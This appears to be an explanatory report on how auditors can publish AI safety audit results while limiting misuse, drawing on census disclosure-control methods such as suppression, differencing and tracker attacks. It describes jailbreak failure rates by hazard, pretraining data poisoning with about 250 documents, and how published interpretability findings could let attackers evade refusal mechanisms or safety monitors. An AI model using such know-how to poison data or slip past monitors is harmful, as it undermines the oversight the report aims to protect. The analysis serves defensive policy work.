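# Releasing audit information about AI systems while limiting misuse

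## What audits reveal about AI systems and how attackers could use it

An AI audit is a systematic assessment of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. Auditors check whether the system complies with the law, whether it meets an industry standard, and whether the company that built it (the developer) has described it truthfully. Companies can audit themselves, but audits by outsiders raise harder questions about disclosure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) shows that several laws already require such audits. New York City, for example, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the result.

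An audit uses and produces information, including evaluation results, facts about training data, findings about a model's internals and records of safeguards. Publishing all this audit information would help people who want to misuse, corrupt or copy the model, but if auditors published none of it, the public would have to rely on the developer's claims. Statistical agencies, which publish tables drawn from confidential records, have worked on a similar problem for decades. They use disclosure control, a set of methods for publishing useful statistics while limiting what the statistics reveal about protected details.

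How much an auditor can learn depends first on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor sends queries and sees the outputs, much as an ordinary ChatGPT user does.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
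- **White-box access:** the auditor sees everything, including the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while it handles a query), and can retrain the model.

An auditor can measure failure rates with black-box access alone, but needs a deeper level of access to make findings about a system's internals. Facts about training data mostly come from documents that the developer hands over.

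### Evaluation results

The plainest product of an audit is a failure rate by hazard category: of all the harmful requests of one sort, the share that drew an unsafe answer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured such rates for eight models whose weights anyone can download. They chose 24 harmful prompts in each of eleven categories and put them to the models first as they stood, then rewritten with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Across all categories the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Four of the categories looked like this:

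| Hazard category | Unsafe answers, plain prompts | Same, as a count out of 192 | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 14.78% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 | 17.67% |

(The counts follow from the design, since 24 prompts put to eight models make 192 answers per category.)

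Many people have a good use for such a table. A customer choosing a model for a public helpline would want it, and so would a regulator deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, says its readers also include researchers, civil society and the general public. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation.

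Attackers would also want separate results for each model. The table pools eight models, so it doesn't show which one most readily gives unsafe answers about weapons. Separate results would let someone seeking that kind of help go straight to the weakest model. Maple and colleagues withheld them partly out of concern about misuse, but the immediate obstacle was accuracy. They would publish such sensitive results only with proper margins of error, which their automated judge could not yet support. Each model's rate in a category rests on 24 plain prompts, so one unsafe answer changes it by about four percentage points. MLCommons does publish grades by hazard for each system on its ordinary safety benchmark, which uses no jailbreaks.

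An attacker who knows in advance which system and which category of misuse are badly defended can skip the targets that take hours to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives some idea of how much time this could save. AISI testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests, in two systems released six months apart. The older system took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the newer one took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best defended areas, and the testers often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas.

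A failure rate gives an attacker limited help, because it contains no working prompt and a determined attacker can find weak systems by trying them. Maple and colleagues ask of each disclosure whether it merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. By that test, exact prompts and reusable templates are clearly riskier to publish than rates, and the rate for a single model falls in between. Publishing the prompts also lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores then mean little.

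Evaluations also measure what a model can do, so their results show an adversary which hazardous tasks it helps with. In AISI's studies, non-experts who used leading models to plan a virus-recovery experiment had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also found that models of that time could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design one from start to finish. Governments need this kind of breakdown to decide where to put their defences, but an attacker could use a more detailed one to decide which steps to give the model and which to get help with elsewhere.

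### Facts about training data

A typical fact of this kind is how much of the training data comes from a given source. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report these shares for Dolma 3, a large text collection for training language models. 97% of its documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.067% come from Wikipedia.

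Auditors use facts about a model's training data to interpret test results and find blind spots. Copyright holders use them to learn whether a developer has used their work. EU law now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must give the amount of each type of data within broad ranges, the names of the web crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of the domains that the provider scraped (a smaller share for small companies).

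A poisoner is an attacker who plants text where a developer will collect it, so that the finished model picks up a behaviour the attacker chose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise small and large models alike.

Graf and colleagues then asked how many web pages a poisoner would have to reach to get 250 documents into a training set through public comment sections. They simulated the process instead of posting anything. Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of the pages in their sample; 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text; and 5.5% of those made it through the filters that remove poor or non-English text. Multiplied together,

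0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. At that rate 250 surviving documents take roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated posting could manage.

A poisoner gains more from knowing whether the developer uses a source at all, when the crawler visits, and which filters the text has to pass than from knowing the source's share of the training data. If 250 documents are enough, a small share offers no protection, because 0.067% of a billion documents is still 670,000. Later training may weaken the planted behaviour, however. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and it showed clearly in the freshly trained models. Training the models to follow instructions then removed much of the preference, leaving about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in one roughly ten times larger.

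Published audit results can also reveal information about the people in the data. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a regulator that checks a screening model for unfairness. The regulator holds a file with each person's protected attributes, the model's prediction and the true outcome, and releases error rates by subgroup. If a subgroup contains two people, either of them can work out the other's result from the published rate. Of all the harms in an AI audit, this is the most similar to the privacy risk that census offices face when they publish statistics.

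### Findings about a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model and try to connect them to its behaviour. A typical finding is an internal signal linked to a behaviour, such as a pattern of activations that appears when the model is about to refuse a dangerous request. Auditors want such findings because outputs alone can mislead them. A model may refuse every test question for a reason that would not make it refuse the next one. Developers can build monitors that detect the signal while the model is in use. Customers and members of the public have little need to know where the signal is, but they have some interest in whether a monitor based on it works.

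Attackers could use the same finding to evade safeguards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two examples. If researchers publish the mechanism behind refusals, an attacker with access to the model can craft queries that don't trigger it. If they publish the features that a safety monitor watches, an attacker can look for inputs that don't activate those features. Someone who can only send prompts has to guess from the answers whether the signal fired, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can check each attempt. The survey recommends withholding some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, but it rejects the conclusion that interpretability research itself should be closed.

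Deep access could help the last adversary, who wants to copy the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with grey-box access can infer a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that white-box access could make it possible to steal the weights. They also consider malicious or careless auditors. An evaluator might use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think auditors are unlikely to leak information, and they expect technical, legal and physical safeguards to contain most of the risk.

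### Misuse and trade secrets

Developers also want to keep audit information private because competitors would like to have it. This interest is legitimate but separate from preventing misuse, and the two are often grouped together. Charnock and colleagues discuss intellectual property and dangerous leaks under the single heading of security risks. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds the reputational and legal risks of publishing findings, which are separate from both misuse and competition.

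One way to separate commercial reasons for secrecy from security reasons is to ask who gains from a given disclosure. The width of a model's layers interests rival developers but is of little use to someone planning a poisoning attack, while a working jailbreak prompt is useful mainly to attackers. The model's weights and a detailed list of scraped websites could help both groups. An embarrassing test result may help neither, in which case neither reason justifies hiding it. The European Commission says its template asks for less detail on some data sources to protect trade secrets, and does not cite misuse as a reason.

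The remedies differ as well. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor largely protects a trade secret, because the main threat is a competitor who would have to break the law to get it. The agreement does much less against an attacker who steals the auditor's files. The danger from a jailbreak may pass once the developer fixes the flaw, but a developer that has released the model's weights cannot fix every copy. When a developer withholds information, the auditor should therefore find out which interest is at stake before accepting a remedy.

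### What a statistical agency does

The US Census Bureau collects answers from households under a pledge of confidentiality, and since 1929 the law has forbidden its staff to release data that could identify an individual. The Bureau also has to publish tables, which states use to redraw electoral districts and governments down to the smallest village use for planning. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats confidentiality as an important aim that does not override the need for useful data. Every protection reduces accuracy or detail, so an agency has to decide how much to give up.

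The risk comes from combining tables that look harmless individually. Between 2016 and 2018, the Census Bureau tested this by attacking its own 2010 publications. Its staff rebuilt individual records from the published tables, matched them by age, sex and city block to commercial data that included names, and estimated that they could identify the race or ethnicity of 17% of the population with high certainty. An outsider would have had less success, since only the Bureau could check the matches against the real answers, and the National Academies knew of no case in which outsiders had re-identified anyone from those tables. The Bureau still changed its methods and, partly as a result, published less detail. One of its main files had 73 tables at the city-block level in 2010 and 36 in 2020.

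The methods of disclosure control fall into four families:

- **Coarsening:** the agency publishes broader categories, or leaves small cells of a table blank.
- **Query limits:** it restricts which questions people may put to the data, and how many, because someone can subtract one permitted answer from another to get at a forbidden one.
- **Noise:** it adds random error to the figures, in the strictest version under a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy.
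- **Graded access:** it lets vetted researchers see more than the public does, under penalties if they disclose it.

In a census, individual records are secret and totals are usually harmless, but in an AI audit the total itself can be dangerous. Noise that hides any single test prompt would still leave a failure rate of 18% looking like roughly 18%, which would reveal the weakness. The census analogy therefore works best when the audit data describe people, and needs more care when the sensitive information is a fact about the model.

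Some of these methods are already in use, though seldom under their statistical names. Maple and colleagues coarsen their results by pooling eight models, and they grade access by keeping the full evidence for authorised auditors. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) recommends similar grading in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, with one level of detail for the public, another for trusted bodies such as governments, and the fullest findings for the developer who must fix the problem. Nobody has yet combined these methods in a census-style system for AI audits. Burnat and Davidson propose a way for an auditor to divide a fixed privacy budget among several harm statistics, but they tested it only on synthetic data. They call the 2020 census system an "operational analogue" and add that it is "not evidence that DP-protected AI harm audits are already deployed" (DP stands for differential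 privacy).

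## Publishing coarse results and withholding cells

The simplest way to protect individual records is to publish totals, which statisticians call aggregation. Until 1850, US marshals posted each household's census answers in the town square, but later censuses published only village totals. A total protects people only if it covers enough of them, because a total for one person reveals that person's record. Agencies therefore set a minimum cell size and leave smaller cells blank, which is called suppression.

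The thresholds have varied widely. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2023) report that the 1970 census left out any table that covered fewer than five households. The National Academies report that, for its detailed tables on racial and ethnic groups, the Census Bureau required a group to have at least 100 members in an area in 2010 and at least 22 in 2020.

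A threshold is not enough if the table also has totals. Suppose an auditor counts the applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected, by office and age, and decides to blank every count below five. (The numbers are invented.)

| Office | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 and over | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 14 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| South | 11 | 13 | 8 | 32 |
| West | 17 | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 28 | 17 | 87 |

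Only the 2 in the North office is below the threshold. If the auditor blanks only that cell, any reader can recover it from the row total, since 25 − 14 − 9 = 2. Blanking the 9 beside it as well doesn't help, because readers can recover the 9 from the column for ages 40 to 59, since 28 − 13 − 6 = 9. The auditor has to blank four cells that form a rectangle, for instance the 9 and the 2 in the North office and the 6 and the 7 in the West office. The totals then allow any number from 0 to 9 where the 2 was.

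Blanking the small cell is called primary suppression, and blanking the other three so that readers can't calculate it from the totals is called complementary suppression. In this table, protecting one number means withholding four of the nine. The protection also depends on readers knowing nothing else. The manager of the West office, who knows that seven of her older applicants were wrongly rejected, can work out the North figure as 17 − 8 − 7 = 2.

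The Bureau's economic censuses use both kinds of suppression. The 1980 population census used only primary suppression and also left out whole tables, according to Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau gave up suppression for the 1990 census because users disliked the gaps and it had realised that the method didn't fully protect people. It switched to swapping, which means exchanging the records of similar households in nearby areas before drawing up the tables.

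### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, is a detailed example of suppression in AI testing, although Maple and colleagues don't use that word. They publish results for each system and results for each hazard, but not for each system on each hazard:

| | All prompts together | By hazard | By type of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
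| Each named system | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| All eight systems pooled | Published | Published | Published |

Each system gets an overall grade and a chart of how often it answered safely before and after the jailbreaks. The coarse grades compare a system's rate of unsafe answers with that of a fixed reference model. A system gets Very Good for up to half the reference rate, Good for between half and one and a half times, Fair for between one and a half and three times, and Poor for anything higher. Excellent requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less. If the reference model gave unsafe answers 10% of the time, systems that did so 6% and 14% of the time would both get Good.

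Maple and colleagues also withhold the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code. They publish the scoring rules and measured error rates of their automated judge, but not its models and prompts, because developers could use those to tune their systems to score well with the judge. One member organisation has reviewed the attack code under the controlled access that MLCommons gives authorised auditors.

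Two of their reasons concern misuse. Nobody can take back a published result, so they treated every disclosure as irreversible. They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically lead to, rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

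These criteria led them to different plans for the two hazards that worried them most. They expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results on indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. They expect to publish results for each system on child sexual exploitation, as the child-safety experts advised.

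The third reason is that they lacked reliable margins of error, which is why they withheld the cells for every hazard, including defamation and intellectual property. With only 24 plain prompts per hazard, those margins would be wide. If a model gave two unsafe answers, its measured rate would be 8%, but even with a perfect judge and randomly chosen prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%.

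The judge adds an error of unknown size. In a sample that people had also labelled, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it had flagged safe answers that often in the benchmark, more than 37.9% of all answers would have counted as unsafe, but the published figure under attack is 18.65%. The judge's error rate must therefore have been different in the benchmark, and nobody knows what it was for a particular model and hazard. Maple and colleagues argue that this affects grades less, because grades compare systems that faced the same judge, though they concede that the errors may not cancel evenly.

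### What buyers and researchers lose

A charity choosing a model for a crisis helpline needs to know how each model handles suicide and self-harm. The pooled rate of unsafe answers to plain prompts in that category is 14.06%, or 27 out of 192. Eight models that each failed three or four times would produce that rate, but so would one model that failed 20 times out of 24 and seven that failed once each.

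A system can have a good overall result even if it fails most self-harm prompts, since these make up only one eleventh of the total. A model that failed 20 of its 24 self-harm prompts and none of the other 240 would have an overall failure rate of 7.6%, below the panel's average of 11.08%. The charity could pick that model based on its overall rate.

Publishing only coarse results makes it harder for outside researchers to explain odd ones. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when jailbreaks were used than when they weren't. The models may have detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge misclassified. Maple and colleagues can't yet distinguish these explanations. A breakdown by model and type of attack would help by showing, for example, whether the improvement came mostly from attacks that encode the request,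 but outsiders need permission to see it.

Evaluators disagree about how much to publish about named models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a table scoring each named model in four broad areas of risk. Content safety scores ranged from 0.51 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, out of a maximum of 1. FAR.AI, a research organisation, went further in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four named models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while the other two models resisted. MLCommons, by contrast, expects to keep named systems' results on weapons private indefinitely.

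Buyers can partly make up for the missing cells with such tables. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index in December to help users and decision-makers choose a model. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. These outside tests use different prompts and scoring rules from MLCommons, and often cover different models, so their numbers can't simply fill the gaps in the MLCommons table. An outside measurement that did match would reveal more than the cell it covered.

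### Working out hidden cells from the totals

In this example, which uses invented numbers rather than MLCommons data, an auditor tests two systems, A and B, on 100 prompts in each of two hazards. The auditor publishes the total failures for each system and for each hazard, but withholds the four system-by-hazard cells.

| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | withheld | withheld | 12 |
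| System B | withheld | withheld | 60 |
| Both | 70 | 2 | 72 |

Call A's failures on hazard 1 *x*. The totals then fix the other three cells:

- A's failures on hazard 2 are 12 − *x*.
- B's failures on hazard 1 are 70 − *x*.
- B's failures on hazard 2 are 60 − (70 − *x*) = *x* − 10.

No count can be negative, so *x* must be between 10 and 12. A therefore failed 10 to 12 times on hazard 1, and B failed 58 to 60 times. An attacker interested in hazard 1 now knows to use B, even though the auditor withheld both systems' counts for that hazard.

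Anyone who then measures one of the four cells with the same prompts and scoring can calculate the other three. For example, if an outside tester finds that B failed once on hazard 2, then *x* − 10 = 1, so *x* = 11. A therefore failed 11 times on hazard 1 and once on hazard 2, and B failed 59 times on hazard 1.

The range is narrow because hazard 2 had almost no failures. If each system and each hazard had accounted for 36 of the 72 failures, *x* could have been anything from 0 to 36. In general, a hidden cell is at most the smaller of its row and column totals. It is at least the row total plus the column total minus the grand total, or zero if that is negative.

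Rounding the totals can hide the exact failure rates from an attacker without hiding which system is weak. Suppose the auditor publishes A's total only as "between 5 and 15" and withholds B's, but still gives the total for each hazard. A's failures on hazard 1 could then be anywhere from 3 to 15, a much wider range than before, but B's would still be between 55 and 67. To hide which system is weak, the auditor would have to coarsen the results until they no longer distinguished A from B, and buyers would then be unable to compare the two.

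The same reasoning gives limited results for the real benchmark. The eight models together gave only three unsafe answers to plain prompts about violent crime, so no model gave more than three and at least five gave none. This is mostly good news about the models, and it shows that pooling hides little when failures are rare.

For most of the benchmark, pooling hides a lot. One extra measurement is enough to solve a table of two systems and two hazards, but a table of eight systems and eleven hazards has 88 hidden cells and 18 independent totals, so completing it exactly would generally take 70 more measurements. However, all eight models have downloadable weights, so anyone can run such tests. MLCommons took its plain prompts from a public practice set of about 12,000, though it hasn't said which 264 it used. An outsider could therefore get a fair estimate of a cell by testing the model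 directly, without subtracting from the totals.

### Comparing successive reports

Subtracting one published table from another can reveal a number that appears in neither. Statisticians call this differencing, and it is easy to do with a series of reports on successive model versions.

Suppose the auditor repeats the test six months later with the same 200 prompts. System B hasn't changed, but A's developer has replaced it with a new version, A2. The new report gives these totals:

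| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A2 | withheld | withheld | 26 |
| System B | withheld | withheld | 60 |
| Both | 85 | 1 | 86 |

B accounts for the same number of hazard 1 failures in both reports, so the rise from 70 to 85 must come from replacing A with A2. A2 fails 15 more of these prompts than A did. An attacker learns that the update weakened the safeguard against hazard 1.

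The second report also narrows the ranges in the first. The two systems now have one failure between them on hazard 2, so B can have failed at most once there. That rules out *x* = 12, which would have required two failures by B. A must have failed 10 or 11 times on hazard 1, and A2 25 or 26 times. Neither report is precise enough to give these figures by itself. (The calculation assumes that B answers the same prompts in the same way each time. Language models often vary their answers, so real results would be less exact.)

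The MLCommons benchmark releases so far don't allow this. The trial version, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, came out in October 2025 with the systems' names removed. The average drop in safe answers under attack was 19.8 percentage points in that version and 7.57 points in v1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as progress in safety, because the two releases used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. For the same reasons, subtracting one figure from the other reveals nothing useful about any model. Version 1.1 will again change the source of the prompts and the design of the judge.

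This protection will weaken as the benchmark changes less between versions. Buyers and regulators want to know whether a new version of a system is safer than the last, and the comparison is only fair if the test stays the same. An unchanged test also makes differencing work. An auditor publishing a series could check each new table against all the earlier ones before releasing it, to see how narrow the ranges for the hidden cells have become.

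### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single city blocks, which had 29 inhabitants on average. It had swapped some household records beforehand but relied mainly on aggregation to protect the tables. It applied a much stricter standard to files of individual records, which named no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

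In the Bureau's attack on its own tables, Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets and tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The method is a reconstruction attack, and it has three steps:

1. Write every published count as an equation about unknown records. If a table gives one man aged 30 to 34 on a block, exactly one record on that block must fit the description.
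2. Have a computer find a set of whole records that satisfies all the equations at once.
3. Have it work out how much any other solution could differ from this one. If no other solution exists, the records are certain to match those from which the Bureau made its tables.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. A table of sex by age listed one man aged 67 to 69, and a table of only White residents also listed one man of that age. A third table showed no Hispanic residents on the block. Anyone who knew that a man of this age lived there could therefore combine the tables to learn his race and ethnicity, though no single table contained all these facts. Only one set of records for the 16 residents was consistent with the full set of tables.

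The solution was unique in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An earlier run without two of the tables on race had solved only 65% of blocks, home to 83 million people. Those two tables therefore exposed another 14 million people, though each table would have looked harmless to someone reviewing it separately.

A rebuilt record that certainly matched the Bureau's internal file could still be wrong about a person, because the file already contained the swapped households. Abowd and colleagues therefore compared the rebuilt records with the original census answers. They found that 91.9% of the records agreed on all characteristics if they accepted the right age band (mostly two to five years wide for adults over 21), and 46.6% did if they required the exact age.

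Matching the rebuilt records to the commercial data with names gave 166 million links, and 68 million of them (41%) identified the right person with the right race and ethnicity. The commercial data were poor; with names and ages as accurate as the census's own, 78% of 268 million links were right. According to the National Academies, the Bureau's earlier estimate of correct matches likewise rose from 17% to 58% of the population with census-quality data.

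### How much of this was guesswork?

A high match rate is worrying only if guessing would have done much worse. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had never compared its early figure, a 46.48% match on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, with the rate that guessing would achieve.

They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and filled them with people whose age and sex they drew at random from the national population. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and looked for each in the simulated blocks. In 52.6% of cases somebody on the block matched by pure chance. Most blocks are fairly uniform in race and ethnicity, so assigning everyone the block's most common combination would be right 77.8% of the time. Together,

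0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409,

or 40.9%, which is not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

Two patterns in the Bureau's results supported Ruggles and Van Riper's conclusion that most matches occurred by chance. First, the match rate was highest on large blocks, although reconstruction should work best on small ones. A large block is more likely to contain any given combination of characteristics by chance. Second, when the Bureau swapped half of all households in another experiment, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles and Van Riper acknowledged that on blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right in only 2.6% of cases, while the reconstruction's match rate was just over 20%. They attributed the difference to the tables giving age in five-year groups, within which a guess at the exact year is right about a fifth of the time.

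Francis argues in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that guessing a block's majority race isn't an attack, because census tables are supposed to show what a neighbourhood is like.

The Bureau's reply accepts part of this. Abowd and colleagues agree that an inference breaches confidentiality only if it depends on the person's own answers. They imagine a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "White" for everyone is right nine times out of ten, and would be just as easy if any one of the nine had stayed out of the census. The guess is always wrong about the tenth resident, whose race the tables reveal only because that person answered. So they compared reconstruction with guessing for people like the tenth resident. The figures below show how often each method was right with the commercial data:

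| People | Rebuilt records | Guessing the block's majority | Guessing in proportion to the block's makeup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone linked | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| People who differ from the majority and are the only one of their sex and age band, on fully solved blocks | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

In the first row, guessing the majority does slightly better across the whole population than the reconstruction, which supports the critics. The second row is evidence against them, since chance can't explain the difference between 95.4% and 3.3%. Ruggles and Van Riper had also argued that an intruder could never tell which inferences were true. But for the 97 million people on fully solved blocks, an intruder can at least tell which records match the Bureau's file.

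The second group is small, at about 560,000 correctly identified people with the commercial data and 2.3 million with the best data, or less than 1% of the population. How much this matters depends partly on what the records contain. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that much of the information is available from voter and property registers. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race and ethnicity only as examples, and that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. The evidence seems strong enough to conclude that aggregation doesn't guarantee protection for everyone, though it doesn't show that outsiders have harmed anyone.

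Abowd and colleagues also considered whether returning to suppression would have solved the problem. Under the 1980 rules, the Bureau would have had to blank up to 83.8% of the cells in the main tables used for drawing electoral districts. Those rules didn't include complementary suppression, so the blanks would have given no provable protection. If the Bureau had instead swapped half of all households, an attacker would still have been right about 76% of the time for the most exposed group. For 2020 the Bureau chose to add noise to the tables, which in its tests reduced that figure to about 22%, roughly the accuracy of proportional guessing.

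AI audits publish far fewer numbers relative to their underlying data. The census tables used in the reconstruction attack contained about 16 independent counts per person. MLCommons published the results of its tests under attack as totals for each of eight systems, eleven hazards and seven attack types. A full breakdown would have 616 cells, but the totals provide only 24 independent numbers, about one for every 26 cells. That is too few to allow reconstruction on the scale of the census, although a cell with very few failures can still leak information.

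The critics' demand for a baseline also applies to AI audits. Attackers can test models themselves, so withholding a cell protects the public only from what the cell would have added to those tests. For an open-weight model, publishing the cell may save an attacker a few hours of work. It could save considerably more work if the attacker can reach the model only through a company's service, where the company can watch for suspicious queries and close the account.

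## Limiting the questions an auditor may ask

An auditor who publishes a table decides in advance which numbers readers get, and some readers will need a number that isn't there. The auditor can instead keep the records on a server and let people ask for the totals they want. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of a hospital database that shows doctors individual records but administrators only summaries. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists studied how to limit the questions people could put to such databases, and how people could get round the limits. They had records about people in mind, so applying their rules to AI audits is an analogy.

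Suppose a developer keeps a log of an evaluation with 200 harmful prompts, 40 in each of five subjects, one of which is chemistry. For each prompt the log gives the subject, the language, any disguise used to get past the model's refusals, and whether the prompt failed, meaning that it drew an unsafe answer. Outsiders never see the log, but they can ask how many prompts of a certain description failed, and an interface returns the exact count. (The numbers are invented.)

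Limits on an auditor's questions are meant to keep secret which individual prompts got past the model's safeguards. An attacker with that information would know which combinations of subject, language and disguise work, without sending the model any suspicious queries. If the log records decisions about people, such as job applicants, the limits are meant to keep each person's result secret.

### Minimum size and the tracker attack

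The simplest limit is a minimum number of records that each question must cover. For example, an interface to data on 200 prompts might answer only questions that cover at least 10 of them. It would then also need a maximum of 190, because otherwise an attacker could ask about all 200 prompts, ask again about all but one, and subtract to get the answer for the one left out.

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that these limits almost never work. Suppose an attacker wants to know about prompt X, the only chemistry prompt in Portuguese. The interface refuses a question about Portuguese chemistry prompts, because it covers only one. The attacker therefore asks two other questions:

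| Question | Prompts covered | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 40 | 9 |
| Chemistry, not in Portuguese | 39 | 8 |

Both questions cover well over the minimum of 10 prompts. The difference in prompts (40 − 39 = 1) confirms that X is the only prompt of its kind, and the difference in failures (9 − 8 = 1) shows that X caused a failure. If the second failure count had been 9, the attacker would have learned that X did not cause one.

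"Chemistry, not in Portuguese" is an individual tracker, a description that helps an attacker find one record. The attacker needs a new one for each prompt. Denning and colleagues also found the more powerful general tracker, which works for every record in the database. Any description can serve as one if it covers at least twice the minimum number of records and leaves out at least that many. In this log, it must cover between 20 and 180 prompts.

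"In English" would do if it covers 120 prompts, of which 35 failed. The other 80 prompts had 25 failures, so the log has 60 in all. The attacker then asks two questions about X:

- Prompts that are in English or are X: 121 prompts, 36 failures.
- Prompts that are not in English or are X: 80 prompts, 25 failures.

Together these questions count X twice and every other prompt once. Subtracting the total leaves X alone:

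36 + 25 − 60 = 1.

The attacker can repeat this for every prompt they can describe, at two questions each, so about 400 questions would recover the whole log.

General trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that a log of 200 records with a minimum of 10 must have one if the records fall into at least 21 distinguishable kinds. Five subjects and eight languages could give 40 kinds. They also cite a result by Schlörer that, when the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible sets of records will serve as trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing.

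The developer could rule out general trackers by raising the minimum above 50 prompts, a quarter of the log. But an auditor could then no longer ask about chemistry or any other single subject, and the log still wouldn't be safe. A pair of descriptions used together can serve the same purpose as a general tracker unless the minimum is more than a third of the log, and even then individual trackers usually exist.

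### Limits on overlap, number and detail

The two chemistry questions have 39 prompts in common, so a limit on overlap would stop the attack. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, calculated how much protection such a limit gives. Suppose every question covers exactly *k* records, any two questions share at most *r* records, and the attacker knows none of the values beforehand. To isolate one record, the attacker then needs at least

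1 + (*k* − 1)/*r*

questions. The attack becomes slower, but it can still work. In one of their examples, a database has four records, each question adds up three of them, and any two questions share two records. If Q1 leaves out the fourth record and Q2, Q3 and Q4 each leave out one of the others, the fourth record is

(Q2 + Q3 + Q4 − 2 × Q1)/3.

If the first, third and fourth records are failures (1) and the second is not (0), then Q1 is 2 and the other three answers add up to 7. The formula gives (7 − 4)/3 = 1, which is correct.

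Strict limits can fully protect a small log. If every question about the 200 prompts had to cover exactly 40 of them, and any two questions could share at most one prompt, an attacker would need at least 40 questions. Those questions would cover at least 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 different prompts, more than the log contains.

However, an honest auditor would also learn almost nothing. They could ask for the failures in each of the five subjects, since those sets don't overlap. The interface would then refuse every further question, because any other set of 40 prompts must include at least eight from one subject. The auditor could never find out whether the model fails more often in Portuguese, or which disguises work best. Denning and Schlorer conclude that overlap limits are of no practical interest, because releasing one overall total would rule out most other statistics.

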